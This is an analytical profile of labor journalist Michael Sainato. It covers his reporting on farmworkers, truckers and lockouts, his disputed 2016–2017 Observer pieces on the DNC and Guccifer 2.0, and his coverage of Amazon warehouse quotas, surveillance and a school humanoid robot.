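# Michael Sainato: from political columns to labor reporting at Guardian US

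## Who is Michael Sainato, and how did a freelance opinion writer become a labor reporter?

Michael Sainato is an American journalist who covers labor for Guardian US, the American operation of the British newspaper the Guardian. Sainato was a freelancer before joining its staff in February 2023, and wrote opinion pieces and political columns early in that freelance career.

Roush (2023), in *Guardian US hires Sainato to cover labor*, announced Sainato's appointment as labor reporter on February 14. The notice, only a few sentences long, appeared on Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism. Roush wrote that Sainato first contributed to the Guardian in November 2014, more than eight years before he got the staff job. Roush also noted that he had a degree in English language and literature from Binghamton University, in New York State, and had been on its cross country team.

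Most other biographical details come from author notes and contributor pages. Truthout's undated note, *Michael Sainato*, lists twelve outlets that have published him. The Guardian, the Huffington Post, the Washington political paper The Hill and the science site LiveScience have national or international readerships. The other eight are regional newspapers, including the Miami Herald, the Baltimore Sun, Cleveland's Plain Dealer and the Troy Record in upstate New York. Sainato also wrote political columns for the Observer, the New York publication that Jared Kushner owned during the 2016 presidential campaign.

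### The turn to labor in 2018

Sainato's shift to labor reporting is visible in articles from the spring of 2018. VICE's *Michael Sainato*, a contributor page at the online magazine, lists six articles. The first, from May 25, 2018, is about the lynching of Mary Turner a century earlier. The second, published a week later, is about Disney World employees in Florida who were living in cheap motels while their unions bargained for a raise. Three days later The Nation, a progressive magazine, ran a Sainato article on a farmworkers' campaign, and in August it ran another on port truckers. The Nation's *Michael Sainato* gives both dates and places the writer in Gainesville, Florida. Sainato may well have written about labor earlier, having contributed to the Guardian for more than three years by then.

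The Nation's *Farmworker Campaign Heads to Wendy’s Headquarters. Will the Fast-Food Giant Finally Listen?* covers a campaign by tomato pickers in the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, which was founded in 1993 and named after a town in Florida. The coalition started the Fair Food Program, an agreement between farmers, farmworkers and the companies that buy the crop. Member companies promise to buy from growers who follow a code of conduct, and pay an extra cent per pound to fund a bonus for the pickers. The code protects wages, prohibits assault and sexual harassment, and gives workers a way to complain without retaliation. A separate body, the Fair Food Standards Council, audits the farms and interviews at least half of the workers there. The program suspends growers who break the code, and member companies may not buy from them until the suspension ends. By June 2018, fourteen large corporations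 had joined, including Walmart and Whole Foods, and pickers had received $26 million in premiums.

Wendy's had not joined. Sainato reported that the chain switched from Florida tomatoes to Mexican ones in 2015. One of its new suppliers was Bioparques de Occidente, a grower that had held workers captive in infested compounds, according to a 2014 Los Angeles Times investigation. The coalition called a boycott, and in March 2018 more than 70 farmworkers and supporters held a five-day hunger strike outside the New York office of the company's chairman. The next step, a protest at the shareholder meeting on June 5, prompted the article.

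Wendy's did not immediately respond to Sainato, so he used the company's earlier statements. Wendy's had said it moved to Mexico for the quality of the tomatoes. Liliana Esposito, its chief communications officer, had written in 2016 that Wendy's should not pay another company's employees, just as it did not pay its suppliers' truck drivers or factory workers, and had pointed to the company's own code for suppliers. The coalition replied that this code fell far short of its own. Sainato took a side, calling the program "remarkably successful" without attributing the judgment to anyone. He supported it with comments from two coalition staff members and an organizer from an allied group, and with a letter by a group of Wendy's investors. He quoted no growers or outside researchers.

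*‘A National Disgrace’*, the August article in The Nation, centers on the legal distinction between employees and independent contractors. An employee at the ports gets hourly pay, paid holidays and sick time, and the employer pays payroll tax. An independent contractor counts as a separate business, covers the costs of the work and gets none of this. Misclassification means treating an employee as a contractor. Sainato's main example was a driver who had hauled for one company at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach for nearly seven years. The company set his schedule and put a GPS tracker on the truck, and the driver said it retaliated against him if he wanted to work for anyone else. He still paid about $2,600 a month for fuel, insurance, parking and maintenance, and earned nothing for the hours he spent queuing for a load.

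Sainato relied on a 2014 estimate from the National Employment Law Project, a group that campaigns for workers' rights, that about 49,000 of the country's 75,000 port truckers were misclassified. Fortune (2014) had used the same estimate and quoted David Bensman, a professor of labor relations at Rutgers, who said of the drivers that "the independence is in name only." The group was not neutral, since it had filed a brief on the drivers' side in a case before the US Supreme Court. But California's Labor Commissioner had also awarded port truckers more than $46 million in misclassification cases since 2011. Those awards do not confirm that two-thirds of port truckers were misclassified, but they show that the practice went well beyond a few firms.

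The money was hard to collect because companies that lost such cases often closed and reopened under a new name. SB 1402, a bill before the California legislature, was meant to stop this. It would require the state to publish a list of trucking companies with unpaid labor judgments, make retailers that kept using them liable for future violations, and make successor companies liable for old ones. The California Trucking Association took no position on the bill but defended contracting to Sainato, saying that about 350,000 of the country's 3.5 million truckers choose to work independently because they can set their own schedules and earn more. That figure covers all trucking, so it does not settle whether a port driver tied to a single company has that freedom, which was the point in dispute. Sainato ended by calling the matter a "crucial fight" and quoting a driver who had become an employee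 after ten years as a contractor and said he was living better.

Sainato went back to the same ports when the pandemic began. VICE's *Coronavirus Is Ripping Away Health Insurance for Hourly Workers*, from March 13, 2020, opens with a hotel housekeeper in Seattle whose week had shrunk from 40 hours to eight. She needed 80 hours a month to keep her health insurance. The hotel declined to comment. The article also reports that a Los Angeles trucking firm had laid off 145 unionized drivers, who could claim unemployment benefits. Many drivers classified as contractors could not, and one of them needed to earn $300 a week just to cover the deductions for truck insurance and plates.

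### Workers' claims and employers' replies, 2019–2020

By early 2019 Sainato had moved to Albany, New York, and was writing for In These Times, a left-wing magazine whose author page lists two articles by him, both filed under labor. The first, *When Your Boss Locks You Out for Nearly 6 Months*, appeared in January 2019 and covered a lockout at National Grid, a British-owned utility. In June 2018 the company had barred 1,250 gas workers in Massachusetts from work during negotiations over a new contract and brought in temporary replacements. The article opens with a service technician who learned of a cancerous tumor shortly before the lockout, then lost the company's health insurance and faced a bill of more than $2,400 a month for replacement coverage.

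John Buonopane, president of one of the two union locals, said the company wanted to give new hires worse benefits than current employees, and that on June 25 it had threatened the lockout unless the union committee unanimously recommended its offer. The unions had proposed to keep working under the old contract during talks. Buonopane also said the replacement workers were unsafe. He said the unions had filed over 200 complaints with the state regulator, and that a replacement worker in Woburn had sent too much pressure into the gas lines of about 300 homes. State officials responded with a moratorium on non-emergency work.

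In an emailed reply that Sainato quoted, a National Grid spokesperson wrote that customers ultimately pay the employees' wages and benefits, so the company had to keep the effect on rates in mind. The reply addressed the first part of the workers' case but not the second, which concerned safety. On safety, the state's moratorium is stronger evidence than the number of complaints, since the unions had a reason to file many. Sainato also placed the dispute in a longer trend, noting that lockouts had grown from under 4 percent of American work stoppages in 1990 to more than 10 percent by 2015. His article came out after a tentative agreement was reached but before the unions voted on it. WBUR's *Unions Agree To Deal With National Grid, Ending 6-Month Lockout* (2019) reported on January 7 that majorities in both locals had approved the contract that day.

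The second article appeared on February 25, 2019, and Workplace Fairness reprinted it with permission as *When a Company Tries to Decertify Its Union*. About 1,800 cable workers in New York City had been on strike since March 2017 against Charter Communications, which sells its services as Spectrum. They now faced a decertification vote, in which workers can remove their union by a majority of votes after at least 30 percent of them sign a petition. The people hired to replace the strikers could vote too. Catherine Fisk, a law professor at Berkeley, told Sainato that this was a standard tactic, in which an employer provokes a strike by refusing to compromise, hires replacements, and hopes that they outvote the strikers.

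Sainato had better evidence here than in the other articles. In These Times had obtained an internal email in which a Charter vice president told workers that the union had "not earned the right to represent you" and that the company hoped they would vote no. Charter's spokesperson said only that the vote was between the employees and the union, which is hard to accept as a full account of the company's role given the email. The email does not prove the union's allegation that the man who filed the petition was a supervisor whom Charter had moved into a technician's job so that he could file it. The regional director of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs such votes, had let the petition go ahead, finding that the union had not proved its claim about his role when he filed.

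VICE's *Indian Workers Who Make H&M Clothes Claim Factory Used Pandemic to Bust Union*, from July 2020, is a harder case to judge. Gokaldas Exports, a clothing maker, had laid off all 1,200 workers at its factory in Srirangapatna, in southern India, and a notice at the site gave a fall in orders caused by the pandemic as the reason. The workers told Sainato this was a pretext. Most of them belonged to a union. Its president said the company had 20 factories, five of which made clothes for H&M, but had laid off workers only at this one.

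According to the workers, H&M was the factory's only buyer over the previous year. H&M said that its orders with the supplier were "on similar levels" to the year before. Gokaldas did not answer Sainato's requests for comment, but The Independent's *Indian factory workers protest after ‘H&M cancels orders’ leaving 1,000 jobless* quoted a company statement that attributed the layoffs to "reduction and cancellation of orders from its customers." The two companies' accounts are hard to reconcile, which lends some support to the workers' suspicion. But H&M was referring to the supplier as a whole, so total orders could have held steady while the Srirangapatna factory lost its share. Even then, someone had to choose which factory would lose orders, and neither company's statement explains that choice.

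### The labor beat

A newspaper's labor beat is the regular assignment of covering workers, unions, employers and labor law, and for much of Sainato's career few American newsrooms had one. Nieman Reports, a magazine about journalism, traced the beat's rise and fall in an article written during the pandemic. The beat took shape during the strikes of the 1930s and was a prized post after the Second World War. From the 1970s, newspapers began to court the affluent readers advertisers wanted and cut back coverage aimed at the working class. Union membership also fell, from 35 percent of workers in the mid-1950s to about 10 percent, and strikes became rarer. By about 2010 the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and the Los Angeles Times had no full-time labor reporter. The recession that began in 2007 made unemployment a leading story, and online publications started hiring labor reporters,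 HuffPost in 2011 and Vice, Vox and BuzzFeed not long after. The pandemic then made workplace safety front-page news. Union membership did not recover (the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, puts it at 10.0 percent of workers in 2025), so the revived beat is less about unions and more about pay, safety and treatment at work. Vice, The Nation and In These Times, the three magazines that ran Sainato's articles of 2018 to 2020, all appear in the Nieman Reports account of the revival. Staff jobs remained scarce, and Sarah Jaffe, a labor journalist, told Nieman Reports that many freelancers covering labor could not find full-time work.

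### Newsletter, interview and recent Guardian work

Sainato also runs a newsletter, *The Labor Report*, which offers subscribers labor news and longer versions of reporting from the Guardian and elsewhere. On January 24, 2022, about a year before the staff job, Sainato was the guest on an episode of The Rogue Scholar podcast, *The State of Labor in the 21st Century with Mike Sainato* (2022). The host, Steven Grumbine, who describes the show as a place where "activism & education meet," billed Sainato as a "progressive powerhouse journalist." The episode's description advertises a conversation about covering unions across the country. Sainato's reason for taking up the subject doesn't appear in that description, the newsletter's description, or the magazines' author notes. The growth of the labor beat made such work easier to sell, but that isn't evidence of Sainato's motive.

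Sainato's title is labor reporter, but he also writes about other subjects for the Guardian. *Michael Sainato*, an automatically compiled profile on the site journalist.net, lists 25 of his Guardian headlines from June to August 2026. The profile is a rough source, useful for showing that articles exist but not what they say. Judging by the headlines alone, eleven are about work, pay or unions, including a federal investigation of the president of the United Auto Workers, the fears of farm workers during immigration raids, and teachers' objections to a humanoid robot in a New York high school. Five are about national politics and the courts. The other nine are general news, such as a tropical storm in Texas, a shooting at a Virginia university, a black bear that injured a teenage hiker, and a plan to cull geese in Alabama. Labor accounts for six of the eight headlines from July but only three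 of the fourteen from June.

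## What did Sainato write for the Observer around the 2016 election, and why was it disputed?

Before covering labor, Sainato wrote about the Democratic Party as a freelancer for the Observer. In three articles between July 2016 and August 2017, Sainato accused the party of favoring Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders, a senator from Vermont, in its presidential primary. Critics disputed what the articles' evidence showed and, in one case, where it came from.

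The accusation was serious because the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's national organisation, had promised to stay neutral. The party's charter requires the chair to show "impartiality and evenhandedness" toward presidential candidates and to ensure that staff do the same. Judge Adalberto Jordan quoted this rule in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Wilding v. DNC Services Corporation* (2019), a ruling in a lawsuit that Sainato also wrote about. On July 22, 2016, three days before the party's convention, WikiLeaks published almost 20,000 DNC emails. They came from the accounts of seven officials, with more than half from communications director Luis Miranda's, according to MPR News' *Leaked Democratic Party emails show members tried to undercut Sanders* (2016).

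Jared Kushner, who had owned the Observer since 2006, was married to Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka and was a leading adviser to Trump's campaign. In Raw Story's *Here's how Kushner newspaper New York Observer gave WikiLeaks and Assange* (2017), Elizabeth Spiers, an earlier editor of the paper, described its editor in chief, Ken Kurson, as a close friend of the Kushner family and a former Republican operative. Sainato, a registered Democrat, was therefore attacking Clinton from the left in a newspaper owned by an adviser to her Republican opponent.

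### The July 2016 column

Sainato's column *Wikileaks Proves Primary Was Rigged* ran on the day of the email release and argued that the DNC had broken its charter by favoring Clinton "long before any votes were cast." Bharata Bharati, an Indian blog, reprinted it, and a HuffPost contributor quoted it at length as pointing to "potential election fraud on a massive scale."

The column quoted two emails to support its claim. In one, Eric Walker, a deputy communications director, noted that Sanders was ahead in Rhode Island and that the state would have few polling places. He predicted that the Sanders camp would "go nuts and allege misconduct" if Clinton did better than the polls suggested. In the other, his colleague Mark Paustenbach wondered about giving reporters a story that the Sanders campaign "was a mess."

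Sainato also complained about superdelegates, the party figures who can back any candidate at the convention, because most of those who endorsed someone before the primaries chose Clinton. He objected that a joint fundraising committee had sent money to the Clinton campaign instead of helping Democrats running for lower offices. He conceded that Clinton had won more votes, but wrote that the party had played down her faults.

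The emails do not support the headline. The Nation, which began publishing Sainato's labor reporting two years later, went through them in the week after the leak. Its article *What the Leaked E-mails Do and Don’t Tell Us About the DNC* reported that the emails causing the outrage all dated from after late April, when most states had already voted. Rhode Island officials, not the DNC, had left polling places closed, and Sanders won the state by 12 points. Paustenbach wrote on May 21, when Clinton led by 272 pledged delegates, and was working out how to answer accusations from the Sanders campaign.

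One of those accusations concerned the DNC's decision to cut off the Sanders campaign's access to a voter database. Sainato mentioned the cutoff but didn't say that the DNC imposed it because Sanders staff had used a software glitch to get into the Clinton campaign's data.

The Nation counted only one email in the leak that suggested intervening in the primaries. In it, Brad Marshall, the chief financial officer, suggested getting someone to ask about Sanders's religious beliefs before Kentucky and West Virginia voted. There is no evidence that anyone acted on it. Sainato's column did not mention this email, which was probably the most damaging in the leak.

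To support the claim that the favoritism began before the voting, Sainato relied on memos released over the previous weeks by Guccifer 2.0, a self-described lone hacker. Judge William Zloch of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida later described one of these memos in his *Final Order of Dismissal* (2017). It was addressed to the DNC, dated May 26, 2015, and proposed ways to "muddy the waters" when Republicans attacked Clinton over ethics and campaign finance. The memo treats Clinton as the party's candidate eight months before the first primary contest, which is some evidence of early favoritism. But its subject was the Republican field, and even the people suing the DNC did not say who had written it.

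Sainato's claim that the DNC had been biased was better supported. The Nation agreed that officials had broken the neutrality rule. Adam Johnson, writing for the media watchdog FAIR, called the bias "endemic and widespread," but said nobody could know whether it had decided the race. The DNC's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, resigned over the emails, and her replacement, Donna Brazile, apologized to the Sanders camp.

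The dispute resumed in November 2017, when Brazile published an account of the fundraising agreement between the DNC and the Clinton campaign. Senator Elizabeth Warren then publicly agreed that the party had rigged the primary (Snopes, 2017), so Sainato's word had some mainstream support. Whether it was accurate depends on what "rigged" means. The emails are strong evidence that party officials broke their own rules to favor a candidate, but they don't show that the officials changed the result.

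### The September 2016 story and its source

In September 2016 Sainato published a story based on an internal memo of the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), which works to elect Democrats to the House of Representatives. Guccifer 2.0 had supplied the memo, dated June 22, 2015. It listed tasks for races in the South, including one for the committee's executive director to call Clinton's campaign manager, Robby Mook, about a district in Florida. Another task, for a second Florida district, was to talk to the Clinton campaign about its targeting. Sainato concluded that the DCCC had been "working in tandem with the Clinton campaign" before the primaries began.

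Josh Marshall, the editor of the liberal news site Talking Points Memo, quoted long extracts from the story and ridiculed it. He argued that top Democrats expected Clinton to win because she was at 61 percent in the polling average that June and Sanders was at 14. He also compared the prose to Russian state media copy and said the memo's lack of scandal suggested that the foreigners handling the hacked emails understood little about American politics. His point about the polls was good. Two planned conversations about House districts are also weak evidence of a plot against Sanders, and the charter's neutrality rule covered the officers and staff of the DNC, not those of the DCCC.

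The larger dispute was about the source. Brian Fallon, a spokesman for Clinton, told Mother Jones that Guccifer 2.0 was "known to be the Russians." He argued that the hackers had created "a pretty direct link between Trump and the Russians behind this hack" by leaking to a newspaper owned by a Trump adviser. The magazine's article, *Clinton Campaign Says There Is a "Direct Link"*, also includes a statement from a second spokesman, Glen Caplin, who called the matter a national security issue. The Trump campaign did not respond to the magazine.

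Sainato replied in a tweet, later deleted, that Fallon's claims were "more Red Dawn Russian conspiracies," a reference to a film about a Soviet invasion of the United States. He said in the same tweet that he, like other reporters, had asked Guccifer 2.0 for documents on Twitter. Guccifer 2.0, an invented persona and so an unreliable source, similarly told Mother Jones that he gave files to anyone who asked and had not known that Sainato was writing for Kushner's paper.

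Other outlets' reporting is better evidence that Sainato's request was not unusual. In August 2016 the New Hampshire politics site Miscellany Blue had published an exclusive from the same committee's files, *Leaked DCCC documents reveal effort to replace Shea-Porter*. In October The Intercept (2016) used documents from Guccifer 2.0 in an article about how the Clinton campaign handled journalists. Reporters could get such files without Kushner's help, and Fallon offered no evidence that Kushner had been involved. Fallon had established that hacked material reached a paper owned by a Trump adviser, which is a good reason to ask questions but does not show a link between Trump's campaign and the hackers.

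How strongly Sainato should have suspected a Russian source depends on what was public at the time. Security firms had blamed Russia for the hacks, and unnamed US officials had told journalists that Guccifer 2.0 had Russian ties. The day after the story appeared, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, suggested that Russia was responsible. But Guccifer 2.0 denied any connection, and the Washington Post had just reported that investigators had no "definitive proof" of Russian tampering with the election.

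The US government formally accused Russia on October 7, about a month after Sainato's story. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, later wrote a memo hostile to the Russia findings. In it, the office said the FBI and the National Security Agency had "low confidence" at the time in attributing the leaks to Russia, but accepted that there is evidence the Russian government directed the hacking. In July 2018, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers and tied Guccifer 2.0 to them.

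On the day of those charges, Marshall wrote in *Kushner’s Pub Was Guccifer 2.0’s Publication of Choice* (Talking Points Memo, 2018) that Guccifer 2.0's role as a Russian operative "was known well before the 2016 election." That is too strong for early September 2016, when the public had well-founded suspicions but no official finding. Still, the suspicions were so widespread that Sainato was wrong to dismiss them as a conspiracy theory. There is no sign that he knew more about the source than other reporters did.

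In November 2017, Foreign Policy published a broader account of the newspaper, *How Jared Kushner’s Newspaper Became a Favorite Outlet for WikiLeaks Election Hacks*. The magazine traced the Observer's friendly coverage of WikiLeaks to 2014, when Kurson helped arrange a meeting in London between freelancer Jacques Hyzagi and WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange. It reported that Observer writers had openly asked for leaks and that the paper became a favored outlet of Guccifer 2.0. Other outlets had also received exclusive documents, but the Observer was the only one whose owner was part of the Trump campaign. Foreign Policy said there was no indication that congressional investigators were looking into Kushner's ownership of the paper.

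Later retellings were less careful. Salon ran a 2019 article headlined *Jared Kushner’s newspaper allegedly coordinated with WikiLeaks during the 2016 election*, but none of the Foreign Policy passages it quotes contain that allegation.

Kurson denied wrongdoing, telling Foreign Policy that he had never communicated with Assange and comparing the charge to the "pizzagate" conspiracy theory. He said the writers who had contacted Assange were freelancers who "didn't operate on Observer's behalf." People familiar with the paper disputed this, DePaolo reported in *Jared Kushner-Owned NY Observer Reportedly Pushed Pro-WikiLeaks Stories*. They said Kurson chose the freelancers and the articles, and one recalled that he would arrive with a finished piece and tell people to run it. Spiers called the freelancer defense "preposterous."

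Kurson's critics have the better argument on this point, because an editor is responsible for what a newspaper prints, whoever wrote it. That does not show that Kushner directed the coverage. Kurson said in another interview that Kushner never pushed for particular stories, although the two talked about politics almost every day.

### The August 2017 article on the DNC lawsuit

Ingram (2016) reported in *One Slightly Used New York Newspaper, For Sale By Trump’s Son-In-Law* that Kushner was looking to sell the Observer in December 2016. By August 2017, Trump was president and Kushner had moved his stake in the paper to a family trust. The Observer was still publishing Sainato's articles about the primary. On August 26, it ran Sainato (2017), *Court Admits DNC and Debbie Wasserman Schulz Rigged Primaries Against Sanders*, about a ruling issued the day before.

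The court had not admitted this. The case began in June 2016, when a Florida law firm sued the DNC and Wasserman Schultz on behalf of donors to the DNC, donors to the Sanders campaign, and registered Democrats. Their main claim was that the DNC had deceived them by promising to be neutral. The DNC asked Judge Zloch to dismiss the case.

At that stage of a lawsuit, the judge has not heard evidence. The judge assumes that the facts alleged are true and decides whether the plaintiffs would then have a case the court could hear. If not, the case ends without the court deciding whether the allegations are true.

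Zloch assumed that the DNC had favored Clinton and hidden it. He then asked whether the plaintiffs had standing, meaning the right to bring their claims in federal court. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Zloch found problems with each group:

- None of the donors said they had read the charter or heard the promises of neutrality before giving money, so they had not connected their donations to the alleged deception.
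- The registered Democrats described a harm that fell on all voters in the primary in the same way.
- DNC donors who feared identity theft did not allege that the hackers had obtained the kind of information needed for it.

The judge dismissed the case and wrote that, as a result, "the truth of their claims cannot be tested in this Court." He also wrote that the order "does not even concern whether the DNC was in fact biased."

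Sainato's article included part of this explanation. Heyes (2017), writing for the website Natural News, quoted a passage in which Sainato acknowledged that courts take a plaintiff's allegations to be true in a class action. (The rule applies to motions to dismiss in general, not just to class actions.) This acknowledgment undercut the article's headline, which Sainato may not have written, since editors often write headlines. But in the same passage Sainato also wrote, incorrectly, that the decision proved the DNC's lawyers right that the party could rig its primaries. The lawyers had argued that delegates could "go into back rooms like they used to" and pick a candidate. Zloch allowed that this might be true in the abstract, but wrote that the DNC had "committed itself to a higher principle" through its charter. Heyes nevertheless told readers that the judge had found that the DNC "most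 definitely did rig" the nomination.

The day after the article appeared, Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, disputed its headline in *Not Quite* (Turley, 2017). He thought the evidence of rigging was "quite strong" but explained that the judge had made no finding of fact. Rachel Stockman was harsher in her Law & Crime opinion piece, *Kushner's Observer Either Doesn't Understand Law or is Trying to Make Clinton/DNC*, calling the headline and story misleading and using the term "fake news." According to an update dated August 28, the Observer had changed the headline and clarified what the order meant.

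The plaintiffs appealed, and in October 2019 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the dismissal, partly for different reasons. Jordan and two other judges held that some of the DNC donors had standing, because they had given money after officials promised neutrality and said they had relied on those promises. These donors still lost because they had not identified which statements persuaded them to give. The court left the plaintiffs free to refile their claims for negligence and breach of fiduciary duty, according to the ABA Journal's *11th Circuit tosses suit claiming DNC unfairly disfavored Bernie Sanders*. Like Zloch, the appeals judges accepted the alleged facts only for the sake of argument, and neither court decided whether the DNC had rigged the primary.

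## How did workplace technology become a recurring subject of Sainato's reporting?

On February 5, 2020, the Guardian published *I'm not a robot*, which Sainato wrote as a freelancer, about conditions at Amazon's warehouse on Staten Island, in New York City. Rina Cummings, a sorter there, described a required rate of 1,800 packages an hour. Technology had appeared in Sainato's earlier labor articles only as a detail, such as the GPS tracker a trucking company put on a port driver's truck. It mattered more to the Staten Island story because an employer can enforce a rate like that only if it can count each worker's output. Sainato returned to workplace technology in 2024, with an article on surveillance at Amazon, and in 2026, with one on a robot in a high school.

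### The Staten Island warehouse

A rate of 1,800 packages an hour is one every two seconds. In December 2019, two former workers from the warehouse told a rally in Queens that they had been given two 10-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch, according to the Ridgewood Times (2019). With those breaks, a twelve-hour shift at that rate comes to 20,100 packages. The two also said that Amazon tracked the breaks, and that they spent almost half of their break time walking to and from the lunch area.

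The figure of 1,800 is Cummings's account of one job, which she was in a good position to know. LaborPress, which covered her experience of the pandemic a year later, described her as a flat sorter who had started two months after the warehouse opened in 2018. Sorting a package that someone else has packed is a short task, so the figure does not mean that everyone in the building handled an item every two seconds.

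Amazon had given its account of the site the previous summer, in NY1's *AI robots and humans inside an Amazon fulfillment center* (2019). The company told the New York television station that its guiding question was how workers interact with artificial intelligence, and that the answer began with safety. Chris Colvin, a general manager, said the robots had safety sensors and hand motion detectors. A sign among the workstations reminded people to stretch before their shifts. Sensors can stop a robot from hitting someone, but they don't reduce the pace of work that Cummings described.

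### How scanning enforces a quota

A production quota is the number of items or tasks an employer requires a worker to complete in a set time. Without scanners, a supervisor enforcing a quota would have to count each person's output or rely on samples. Warehouse workers scan each item to record where it is, and matching those scans to the person logged in at the station shows how many items that person handles in an hour. Management can then compare this number with the target and with everyone else's.

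Short absences show up quickly in such a measure. Someone who sorts 30 packages a minute and steps away for three minutes will finish the hour at 1,710, which is 5 percent below the quota. To make up the difference, they would have to sort almost 32 a minute for the other 57 minutes.

In *Fairwork Amazon Report 2024*, Ustek Spilda, Brittain and colleagues (2024) described how this works in Amazon's British warehouses. Fairwork is a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. Workers who handle goods have a target they call "the rate," and one said that leaving for two or three minutes was enough to lower it. Amazon records their performance in software called ADAPT (Associate Development and Performance Tracker). A worker who falls too far behind can get coaching or a negative ADAPT. One worker said that three negatives lead to a meeting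 and a warning, after which the worker can't transfer to another department or warehouse for six months.

The workers did not know how Amazon calculated the rate, and some did not know their own target. Amazon had explained part of the method to a parliamentary committee in 2023, saying that it combined an individual rate with a site rate, which was based on the average speed of the site's employees over the previous four weeks. It told the Fairwork researchers that it did not use "some faceless algorithms" and that a new rate was "simply an outcome of an improved process."

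That is probably true in some cases, but a four-week average rises whether people work faster because the process has improved or because they fear a warning. If a group of new workers rushes, everyone's next target rises. Fairwork's *New report reveals how AI and robotics are changing the experiences* (2024) summarizes signs of this. Workers on fixed-term contracts felt more pressure to hit their targets because they wanted permanent jobs, and their speed raised the pace expected of everyone. Workers also believed that managers looked at the slowest 5 percent. If so, some people would always be at risk, however fast the whole warehouse worked.

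### The Fairwork study and the MIT survey

The Fairwork researchers interviewed 22 workers from several types of Amazon facility, spoke to managers, and visited two sites in Manchester. They did most of the fieldwork between April 2023 and April 2024. Their report is the best available check on the Staten Island workers' complaints, though it covers another country and a later period.

It supports Amazon on one point. In warehouses without robots, workers walked 15 kilometers or more a day to fetch and store goods. In newer warehouses, robots carry the shelves to workers at fixed stations, and some people who had worked in both said parts of the job had become easier after they moved to the newer ones.

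The same people said the pace had gone up. One recalled a rate of about 70 items an hour at a manual site and at least 180 at a robotic one, or about 51 seconds per item compared with 20 or less. Another worker mentioned rates of 350 and 400, or one item every nine or ten seconds. Some interviewees found the fixed stations isolating, and one called the picking station "a kind of cage." Almost all described persistent aches and pains.

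Some evidence for the faster pace doesn't depend on workers' memories. Amazon's warehouse robots come from Kiva Systems, which it bought in 2012 for $775 million. According to a 2008 article quoted by Ustek Spilda and colleagues, a worker's output was 200 to 400 items an hour in a conveyor-based warehouse and 600 with Kiva's robots, which could bring a new item every six seconds. A higher pace was one reason to buy the robots.

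Twenty-two interviews cannot show how common these experiences are. The researchers also visited picket lines and got background information from organizers at the GMB, a union that was campaigning for recognition at Amazon, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. The report is useful mainly for explaining how the system works and what it is like to work under it.

In a survey by UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, 53.5 percent of current Amazon workers said they were afraid of being fired for missing productivity targets. But unions have an interest in the result, and unhappy workers are more likely to answer a union's survey.

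Amazon also cited a survey in July 2025, when the Thomson Reuters Foundation asked it about automation for an article published in BusinessWorld, a Philippine newspaper. The survey, which Amazon commissioned with MIT in 2024, found that 60 percent of employees across nine countries who work with robotics and AI expected positive effects on their productivity and safety.

This study is much broader than the Fairwork interviews, and it is a good reason not to assume that workers generally dislike automation. But it does little to address the complaint about quotas. It measured people's expectations, which may differ from what happens to them, and a worker could welcome a robot that does the lifting while objecting to the target that comes with it. Productivity is also an odd benefit to count here, because a worker who goes from 70 items an hour to 180 has become more productive, and that increase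 was the complaint. Amazon commissioned the study, but that is a smaller concern, comparable to the unions' role in theirs.

In the same article, Amazon said it set "safe and achievable expectations" that took into account a worker's experience and the performance of colleagues, and that it measured performance only while an employee was logged in at a station. The leader of a Polish union said over 44 percent of the employees in its survey had given up breaks to meet a target. Amazon replied that around 80 percent of its employees in Poland ate in the canteen and the rest brought their own food, which doesn't show that they take their full breaks.

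The evidence on injuries is harder to weigh. Amazon told the Fairwork researchers that it had 50 percent fewer injuries than other retail and logistics businesses in the UK, and told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that injuries needing more than basic first aid had fallen by 34 percent in five years. After an investigation, the US Senate's health and labor committee (HELP) concluded that Amazon's workers were injured at "extremely high rates." It blamed the company's focus on productivity and the repetition of the same movements hundreds or thousands of times a shift. These claims can all be true, since the committee was writing about American warehouses and a rate can fall for years and still be high. Amazon reports that strains, sprains and similar disorders make up 57 percent of its recordable injuries worldwide, which is consistent with the committee's account of the type of injury.

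### Surveillance and labor law, 2024

By 2024 Sainato was on the staff of Guardian US and writing about whether workplace monitoring was legal. The Guardian's *You feel like you’re in prison* (2024) covered workers' claims that Amazon's surveillance violated labor law. It was published on May 21, two weeks before the Fairwork report.

Seema Patel, a lecturer at Stanford Law School, told the Guardian that AI allowed employers like Amazon to record and process video of their workers around the clock. Employers could then use the data to discipline hundreds of thousands of people, she said, on a scale that "no human manager or group of managers" could match. A scanner records only completed tasks, but video could also show what workers do between them, including whom they talk to, which matters to people trying to organize a union.

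Patel was describing what the technology makes possible, which does not show that Amazon uses it that way. In a more limited example from the Fairwork report, Amazon has cameras with image-recognition software at the stations where workers shelve products. Their stated purpose is to confirm where each product went. The researchers did not report that managers used those images for discipline. They concluded that monitoring in general made people work harder, because workers knew that Amazon was measuring them but not exactly how. One worker said, "All we know is you have to work like hell."

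### The Salamanca robot

In July 2026 Sainato wrote about a humanoid robot that teachers objected to before it arrived. The school board in Salamanca, a town of about 6,000 people on a Seneca Nation reservation in western New York, approved the purchase in June, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Salamanca High School plans humanoid robot teaching assistant* (2026). The district announced a pilot program for its high school on July 10, and four days later the news site New York Focus brought the story to a wider audience.

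The robot, nicknamed Sally and made by the Las Vegas company Realbotix, has silicone skin, long brown hair and movable arms, but its legs don't move. *Aborted plan for life-like robot in NY classroom alarms state teachers union* (Gould, 2026) reports a price of nearly $58,000, including software that would let students talk to an avatar of Sally on their laptops. Superintendent Mark Beehler said students could ask Sally for help with programming and learn how to maintain a robot. He argued that they otherwise had to travel one to two hours to see new technology, and said a robot could not replace a human in a school.

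Sainato's article quoted an objection in its headline, "Really inappropriate." The journalist.net profile lists the teachers' complaints as student privacy, data collection, a lack of consultation, and the worry that humanlike machines would dehumanize education. It also says that local Native American residents, some of them Seneca, objected that trying out the robot at a school with many Native students recalled the boarding schools where earlier generations of Native children had been experimented on. The profile is a secondhand source, but Sainato seems to have added this objection to the coverage, since Gould and the news agency story that NPR carried both mention the reservation but not the objection.

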